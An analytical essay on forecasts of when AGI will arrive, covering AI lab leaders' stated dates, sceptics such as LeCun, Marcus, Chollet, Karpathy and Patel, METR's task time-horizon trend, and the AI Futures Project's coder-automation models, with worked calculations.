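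In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, changing only the wording of the question produced two dates 56 years apart, a larger gap than any between the groups' main forecasts. A ten-year difference between two groups that answered different questions is therefore poor evidence that they disagree about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute could learn more by giving its panel AI Impacts' exact question about tasks, or AI Impacts could ask researchers about LEAP's definition. Any remaining difference would then come from who was asked and when.

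Forecasts may also depend on how much attention people pay to AI. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey spend about a quarter of an hour on dozens of questions, while Metaculus users choose to forecast AGI and can return to it for years. Metaculus users therefore have more chance to learn, but they are also more likely to be people who find AGI interesting and perhaps likely. Greater attention has not guaranteed accuracy. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that even superforecasters have mostly expected too little progress on nearer-term questions.

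## Dates from laboratory heads, and the case for later ones

The heads of the leading AI companies expect AGI sooner than almost any surveyed group does. Their dates mostly fall between 2026 and 2029, though each is predicting a different milestone.

| Who | When | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | Probably before January 2029 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
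| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Even chance within one to three years, 90% within ten |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 (reported) | "Minimal AGI" | 65% by 2028 |

Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term as president. In the same month he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", a line that ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) still quoted over a year later. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which somebody could at least try to grade. But Altman has since lost interest in the term. By an interviewer's account, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Sir Demis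 Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he called AGI underdefined and wished everyone would agree that it had already gone by. OpenAI has a firmer date for a narrower goal. It aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, works through a computer, needs no body, and can spend days or weeks on a task by itself. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he said at Davos in January 2025 that he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, which would mean 2027 or 2028. Thirteen months later he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the odds in the table, which moved the end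 of his range back by about a year. His reason is that AI's abilities have risen smoothly with computing power and training for a decade. He was least sure about work that nobody can check quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

At Davos in 2026, Musk did not explain how anyone would tell that an AI was smarter than every person. He had earlier forecast the same milestone for the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as missed.

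### Hassabis's changing date

In October 2026, Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal magazine that he now expected AGI within two to three years. Earlier in the year he had thought it was three to five years away, according to Mint's reprint of the magazine's profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His public forecasts since the start of 2025 have moved less steadily than these two suggest.

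| When | What Hassabis said | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | Could be five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| Around the end of May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

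The October date is several years earlier than the one he gave in January 2026, but almost the same as the one in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025).

Part of the change may come from how Hassabis defines AGI. He has always said that AGI must have all of people's cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In January 2026 he added physical intelligence to the definition, mentioning elite athletes, and said robots were still far off. The October profile describes AGI as the full cognitive range of the human brain. If he no longer counts athletic skill, one would expect an earlier date.

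The abilities he considers missing have changed little. In Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he listed continual learning, better memory, and long-term planning, and thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. Armstrong and Sotala called such breakthroughs insight, and nobody can schedule them, so a range of two to three years seems too narrow unless he believes his researchers have already found what they need. He told the magazine that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes some of his confidence to progress with AI agents. It also reports that he admitted using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AGI seriously, which makes his statements less reliable evidence of what he believes.

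### Legg's forecast since 2009

Shane Legg forecast AGI for around 2028 before he, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he estimated the probabilities more carefully, 2025 remained the most likely year, but the mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

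He gave two reasons. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, after which a lack of computing power would probably no longer prevent AGI. He also thought neuroscience was showing how to design AGI. Researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. They understood the cortex, the brain's outer layer, much less well, but he guessed that machine learning would produce something that could do its job within ten years.

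Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected in the comments that 90% was far too confident when other well-informed people disagreed, such as Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and the mind. Legg replied that hardly anyone followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that this was probably a biased sample.

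Legg's reasons have held up fairly well. The fastest supercomputer of 2020 reached a little under half the speed he predicted, and another passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022. Neural networks became far more powerful within ten years, though with less help from neuroscience than he expected. At the end of 2011, Legg (2011) also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Readers who later checked the prediction thought separate systems could do these things by the deadline, but nobody had combined them. The closest match they found was DeepMind's Gato, which appeared in 2022 and handled images, text and a robot arm, but not sound.

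Today Legg attaches the date to what he calls minimal AGI. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defined it as an AI agent that can manage, at a minimum, any mental task an ordinary person can. He would test for it in two steps:

1. Give the system a large collection of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, on which testers know how well people typically perform. If it falls short on any of them, it is not AGI.
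2. Let a team of people examine the system for a month or more, looking inside it if they like, for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and it cannot. If they find none, it is AGI for most practical purposes.

This standard is lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's in that the machine only has to match a typical person, not beat nine professionals out of ten. It is higher in that Legg allows no failures, while the institute lets the machine fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. A model that proves new theorems but can't count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram would not qualify. Legg said current systems are weak at this kind of visual reasoning and at learning a new job over time, but he saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing either. More of the right data should help with diagrams. For learning, developers might store new experiences in a separate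 memory and gradually train them into the model.

He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He expected full AGI, which also matches people's most extraordinary achievements, three to six years later. This distinction makes it harder to tell whether his forecast has stayed the same, because his 2009 phrase "roughly human level" could have meant either. If it meant full AGI, the date has slipped into the 2030s. Hassabis remembers a 2010 estimate of twenty years, which would give 2030, and considers it "pretty much on track", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

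Even if the target is the same, Legg could not have kept the same date without becoming more optimistic. In a 2011 interview he gave AGI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no wars or other disasters. If his probability rose evenly between 2018 and 2028, it stood at 38% for the end of 2025. AGI did not arrive by then, so that 38% was gone. The remaining 62% consisted of 12% for the next three years and 50% for later or never:

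chance by 2028, given no AGI by the end of 2025 = 12 ÷ 62 ≈ 19%

To give AGI by 2028 a 50% chance in December 2025, he must have thought the progress since 2011 was about four times as likely (50 ÷ 12) if AGI was going to arrive by 2028 as if it was not. Deep learning's success could well justify a change of this size, but his steady date therefore depends on later events as well as on his 2009 prediction.

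Legg's date has nonetheless held up better than most. Published researchers gave a median of 2061 in a 2016 survey, and their estimates in later surveys have moved closer to his. This is some evidence of good judgement, but weak evidence that AGI is close, because a forecaster can be right about the direction of a field and still be ten years early on the last step. Luck also plays a part, since so many people made guesses that some were bound to choose a year that still looks plausible.

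According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg said in September 2026 that he was still comfortable with 50% and that it was premature to claim AGI already existed, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had done. In late November Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate to 65%. That is a fairly modest change, requiring evidence about 1.9 times as likely if minimal AGI will arrive by the deadline as if it won't.

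Inc. Russia connected the new figure with several scientific results that month. The most striking was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude. A computer had checked the proof, which ran to more than 17 million lines, and an outside specialist had completed further technical tests, but the institute that offers a prize for the problem had not recognised it as solved. If these results were Legg's reason, they are an odd one, because whether a system counts as minimal AGI depends on how well it does the tasks it is worst at, which a great proof does not measure. The results would be better evidence about full AGI, which has to match people's greatest intellectual achievements.

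### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

Company heads have reasons to give early dates. Investors pay more for a company that might soon automate most office work, and researchers would rather join one. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hassabis himself complained in January that AGI should not become a marketing term.

How far to discount a date depends on how likely the speaker was to give it without believing it. If, for example, 90% of company heads who privately expect AGI within three years say so in public, and 60% of those who don't expect it say the same, then hearing one of them say it multiplies the odds that he believes it by only 1.5. Legg's date needs a smaller discount than the others because he chose it before he had a company to promote. Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that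 builds an alternative to language models, and Marcus has staked much of his public reputation on the limits of those models.

The usual reply is that company heads know things that outsiders don't. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the speed of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He was commenting on METR's eleven-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training since July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that the recent acceleration is visible only if you count these models.

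Insiders have an advantage, and company heads have been less wrong than their critics suppose. Todd found that they were a little too optimistic about the past eighteen months, while most other groups were too pessimistic. But access to an unreleased model puts an insider only months ahead of the public. It helps a lot in predicting next spring's products and much less in predicting whether researchers will solve continual learning by 2028.

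Internal data can also support later dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI and Google figures on how AI performs in their own research work. He concluded that AI handles much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends and well-known forecasts imply, because real work is messier than tests a computer can grade.

### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

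AAAI did not ask these people for a date, though journalists often cite the figure as a rejection of the companies' dates. Hassabis expects AGI by 2029 and could still have answered as the 76% did, because he thinks it probably needs a breakthrough or two. The term "current approach" is also hard to define. In early 2025 companies had only recently begun training models to reason at length, and a respondent might have regarded this as either more scaling or a new method. The survey shows that most of these researchers expected something to be missing, and five well-known critics have tried to say what it is.

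LeCun's answer is a model of the physical world. A language model learns from text, and people seldom write down what every child knows about how objects fall, bend and block one another. In his talks he compares the amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that AI needs to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting what happens next in a simplified internal description of the scene, rather than predicting every pixel.

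He has also argued that mistakes accumulate when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a chance *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 words is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 words almost never. The formula is correct only if a model can't recover from its mistakes. Models that reason at length often notice an error and go back, and they do better on hard problems when they write more, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

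LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better, especially if AGI is defined to include robots. The best reply is that a model may not need a child's experience to do purely cognitive work, such as drafting a contract or improving a program. Hassabis takes a middle position. He told Kantrowitz that large models would certainly be a key component of AGI, and that the only question was whether anything else would be needed. LeCun disagrees with the companies more about methods than about dates. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and said this was compatible with Altman's estimate of a few thousand days until superintelligence.

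Marcus thinks that neural networks generalise unreliably to cases unlike their training data. He demonstrated this in the 1990s by training small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number, the networks copied the other digits correctly but still ended it with 0. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy every digit, but none of the numbers in the networks' training had ended in 1.

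Today's models are trained on so much data that far fewer cases are new to them, and they can write a short program that applies a rule exactly. Marcus regards the use of such programs as support for his view, because he has long said that AI should combine neural networks with explicit rules. The disagreement is now mostly about how much of people's work consists of unfamiliar cases. A model that handles 99% of a lawyer's questions may still be dangerous if it doesn't recognise the other 1%.

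In mid-2026 Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI this decade, using Hassabis's January definition, which includes the abilities of Einsteins, Picassos and athletes. Legg's minimal AGI could therefore arrive in 2028 without proving Marcus wrong.

François Chollet proposed another measure of progress, based on the distinction between skill and intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If one chess player needs a hundred games to reach the same standard that another reaches after a million, they have the same skill, but the first learns far more efficiently. Chollet made a set of puzzles called ARC to test this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in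 each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

A defender of current methods can reply that companies don't need efficient learners. If a model requires a million examples to learn bookkeeping, its developer pays for them once and can then run as many copies of the model as it wants. This approach works only where examples exist, so Chollet's objection remains strong for new research and for jobs that differ from one office to the next.

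Results on his own test also changed his mind. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 5% of the puzzles. In December of that year OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, solved 76%. Chollet said o3 was not AGI, but accepted that it could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way earlier models could not. In 2025 he shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five. He has since helped produce harder versions of the test, and newer models have improved quickly on those too.

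Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents could not learn continually, used computers poorly and did not handle enough kinds of input. Based on his fifteen years in the field, he judged that these problems could be solved but would take about ten years.

Karpathy had learned from self-driving how long the last part of a project can take. A car that drives correctly 90% of the time makes a good demonstration, but a product needs 99%, then 99.9% and so on, and he found that each additional nine took about as much work as the one before. If each takes two years, a system that is 90% reliable today needs eight more years to reach 99.999%. Brooks made a similar argument from driverless cars in 2019. The best reply is that most work doesn't need so many nines, because a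 colleague can review a faulty report before anyone acts on it, which isn't possible with a car's decision to brake. Karpathy thought important software was closer to driving, since one mistake can expose millions of people's private data.

Two months later he was calling the new coding agents a "powerful alien tool" that was transforming his profession, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. He had changed his mind about how useful the agents had become, but not necessarily about when AGI would arrive, since that estimate depended on several abilities that a better programming tool would still lack.

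### Patel and learning on the job

Patel made the most practical objection in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, a June 2025 essay. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by doing tasks such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. The models did each task fairly well but never got better at it. A human assistant who starts at the same level becomes valuable over six months by learning what the employer likes and noticing what went wrong.

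He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one. No student will learn to play well by reading the instructions, however good they become. Users of a language model are in the teacher's position, because they can improve the instructions but the model doesn't learn from practice.

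Developers can reply that a model with a large enough memory may not need to change. If it can consult notes on every previous job, it may behave as though it had learned. Legg's idea goes further, since it would train such notes back into the model. Patel doubted that written notes could capture everything a person picks up from practice, and therefore gave separate dates for two abilities. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from beginning to end, including chasing missing receipts, by 2028. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

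In November 2026 he moved to earlier dates. Zvi Mowshowitz lists him among several forecasters who did so after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. Rodriguez also says, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that experts who had expected such acceleration later changed their minds because of the report. Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra also issued warnings.

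METR's finding weakens Patel's argument indirectly. He had expected a long wait partly because continual learning was a hard problem for human researchers. If AI makes those researchers much faster, they may solve it sooner, even with models that forget everything they did the day before. METR did not find that AI could now learn on the job. Human researchers at Anthropic still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants, so the researchers could remember what the models forgot.

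## Forecasts from the length of task an AI can finish

Patel complained that a language model does not get better at a job over six months. METR measures something easier to test, the length of task that a model can finish by itself. This measure, the time horizon, has grown steadily enough since 2019 for forecasters to extrapolate it, as Cotra did with computing power. Because the horizon is based on what models can already do, forecasters don't have to guess how much computation would match a brain's, but they still have to decide how long a horizon would amount to AGI.

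### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is a length of task in skilled-human working time. A model with a two-hour horizon can complete tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes them much faster. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which they calculate in five steps:

1. Collect tasks that a computer can mark. METR used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longest asks for a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours.
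2. Time skilled people on the same tasks. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks it had to rely on its researchers' estimates.
3. Run each model about eight times on every task and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve to the success rates and read off the task lengths at which the model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.
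5. Plot the horizons against the models' release dates and fit a doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 0.86, the chance reaches 80% for tasks of about 3.2 hours. This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

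A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to the next. According to METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds to 110 minutes. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, and the 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate.

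### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table shows how the 50% horizon of leading models grew after 2023. The first four values come from a revision that METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
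| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

For the January revision, METR enlarged its set of tasks and retested 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by more than half from 2 hours 17 minutes on the old tasks, although the model had not changed. The revision gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Most later estimates of the recent doubling time are about four months.

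By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest available. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's margin of error for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

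METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

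### Extending the trend to a year's work

A working year is about 2,000 hours. To get there from 16 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, which takes seven doublings:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7

Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at seven months each. The 80% horizon needs about 9.3 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, because METR had measured it at only 3.1 hours by May 2026. The table counts from that month.

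| Horizon of one working year | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| At 80% success | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The choice of doubling time matters more than the starting measurement. If Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon were 32 hours, the dates in the top row would be only four or seven months earlier. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does this calculation more formally. It fits separate lines to the data since 2019 and since 2023, leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, and repeats the calculation with 10,000 random selections of models. The resulting range of dates reflects differences between models, but not doubt about whether METR chose the right tasks.

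Progress since the original paper has been closer to the shorter doubling time. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, doubling every seven months would have given about six hours a year later, and doubling every four months would have given nearly 15. METR measured at least 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues had extended the slower trend to tasks of one month (167 working hours) and arrived at mid-2029, but warned that the trend since 2024 pointed to 2027. Going from 16 hours to one month takes about 3.4 doublings, which at four months each gives mid-2027.

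The faster trend also weakens an early argument against near dates. In 2025 Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to reading the study as confirmation of AGI within five years, and argued that the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. This was reasonable while the seven-month trend seemed the better guide, because on that trend task length would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to one working year by the middle of 2031.

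A model with a one-year horizon would still not be equivalent to an employee with a year to spend, because METR times people who are new to the project. When METR gave outside contractors its own programming jobs, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. If that ratio held for long projects, work that took a contractor 2,000 hours would take somebody who knew the code only three to ten weeks. The ratio probably shrinks, because a contractor who spends a year on a project gets to know it. But Patel says models cannot learn on the job in this way, and a test made of shorter tasks provides little evidence about whether they can.

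### Clean tasks, human time and the 50% bar

METR's critics mostly accept that AI can finish longer and longer tasks in its tests, but they doubt that this shows much about ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences between the tests and ordinary work that METR itself had listed. A computer marks every task, no task involves other people or other AI agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. A programmer at work has to find out what a customer wants, discuss it with colleagues and avoid harmful mistakes such as deleting the customer's data.

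Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as being unlike familiar problems or taking place in surroundings that change. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. If the same is true of ordinary work, messiness only delays the forecast dates. A model whose horizon is ten times shorter on messy work is 3.3 doublings behind, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The delay would be much longer if models improved more slowly at messy work. METR's test can't rule this out, because even its messiest tasks had to be ones a computer could mark. Naam argues from companies' internal data that the horizon is growing more slowly for real research work.

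Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to using human time as a measure of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but calls this measure the flawed premise of the whole exercise. Judging whether a stack of objects will fall takes a person a second but can be hard for a model, which can translate a book in minutes. Within METR's tasks, though, human time works fairly well, explaining 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks, also found human time a good guide to difficulty overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon falls in that range, so the kink may distort the trend for 2023 and 2024. Neither result supports using human time to compare programming with other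 kinds of work, such as nursing or film criticism.

In May 2026 Marcus also criticized the 50% success rate, arguing in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a graph with such a low threshold does not address. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's first published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

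At higher rates the horizon shrinks much further. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's length of work:

chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

If an AI's 50% horizon is 16 hours, its 99% horizon would be only about 14 minutes, or about four or five minutes on METR's own curve. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, because METR would need many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result.

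The people in METR's study were not very reliable either, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks, so a model that succeeds half the time is not far behind them. A company that can check results cheaply can also let a model try several times, although this helps less when the model fails some tasks on every attempt. Marcus is right that a 50% horizon doesn't show when a company could leave an AI unsupervised. But the 80% horizon doubles about as fast as the 50% horizon, so a stricter standard delays the forecast by a year or two rather than refuting it.

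### Turning a horizon into a date

METR's trend gives a date for a horizon, and a forecaster still has to connect the horizon with AGI. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, does this by way of three milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
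- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project treats this as AGI.

Only the Automated Coder (AC) milestone has a required horizon. Each forecaster chooses the 80% horizon they think an AC would need. The project's AI Futures Model converts this into the effective compute needed to build one, then simulates how quickly effective compute grows as AI takes over more of the coding. For SAR and TED-AI, the model estimates how fast research goes once AI does the coding. That speed depends largely on how much computing power is available for experiments and how good AI becomes at choosing them, which Benaich calls scientific taste.

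Nobody knows what horizon AC requires. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate from three years to one because the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. A company may keep its programmers because they know what its customers want, no matter how long a task AI can finish.

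The forecast depends even more on whether the doublings get faster. One reason to expect this is that AI may speed up AI research. Another is that a longer task may require few new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs to learn less to manage a two-month one than a beginner needs to go from one hour to two. Kwa and colleagues also point out that an AGI could have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If the next doubling takes *T* months and each one after it takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

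T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If *T* is four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so that *r* is 0.9, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029 if the count starts in May 2026.

This feature drew the best-known criticism of the original model, which the project published with *AI 2027*. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal pointed out that with growth of this kind, the starting horizon hardly affects the result. In the example above, an AI with a horizon of one second would also reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. Titotal added that such a curve fitted METR's past data badly. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible.

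Both had a point. If an AGI can do tasks of any length, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially before AGI arrives. But this doesn't establish when the speed-up begins or how strong it is, and forecasts are sensitive to its strength. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the horizon would take 80 months to become infinite instead of 40. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to four, but the data don't yet show whether this is the start of a continuing acceleration or a single step when developers began training models to reason at length.

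### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when AC will arrive. Its forecasters prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

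Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, 20 at AC and a doubling time of five months. This gives

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed at AC | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2 now | 33 | May 2029 |
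| Uplift of 1.04 now | 44 | April 2030 |

The uplift needed for AC is easier to estimate than a horizon, and errors in it matter less. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast by less than four months. The present uplift is the weak point because the evidence for it conflicts. A METR study published in February found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. In April, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 on average. Kokotajlo settled on 2.

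Self-reports are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up work. The programmers whom AI tools slowed down in METR's earlier study believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate, but argue that the trend is still informative unless the exaggeration is growing. It could well be growing, because employees who read every week that AI is transforming their work may credit it with more. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of this rise came from an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and allowing for it lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought progress was slower.

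The project's other new method uses AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had already noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's multiplied by twelve) was growing about tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. Customers pay for help with messy work as well as clean tasks, so revenue avoids one objection to METR's trend. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how many companies have tried the product, and it is hard to say what level of revenue would indicate that AI could replace every programmer at Anthropic.

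All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method sets only the effective compute that AC requires, and the same model then estimates how quickly companies will reach it. The same few people also chose the inputs, knowing roughly what dates the older method gave.

### How the authors' dates have moved

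*AI 2027* places the arrival of AGI in 2027 as the most likely single year. People often treat that year as its prediction, but when the scenario appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was about 2031.

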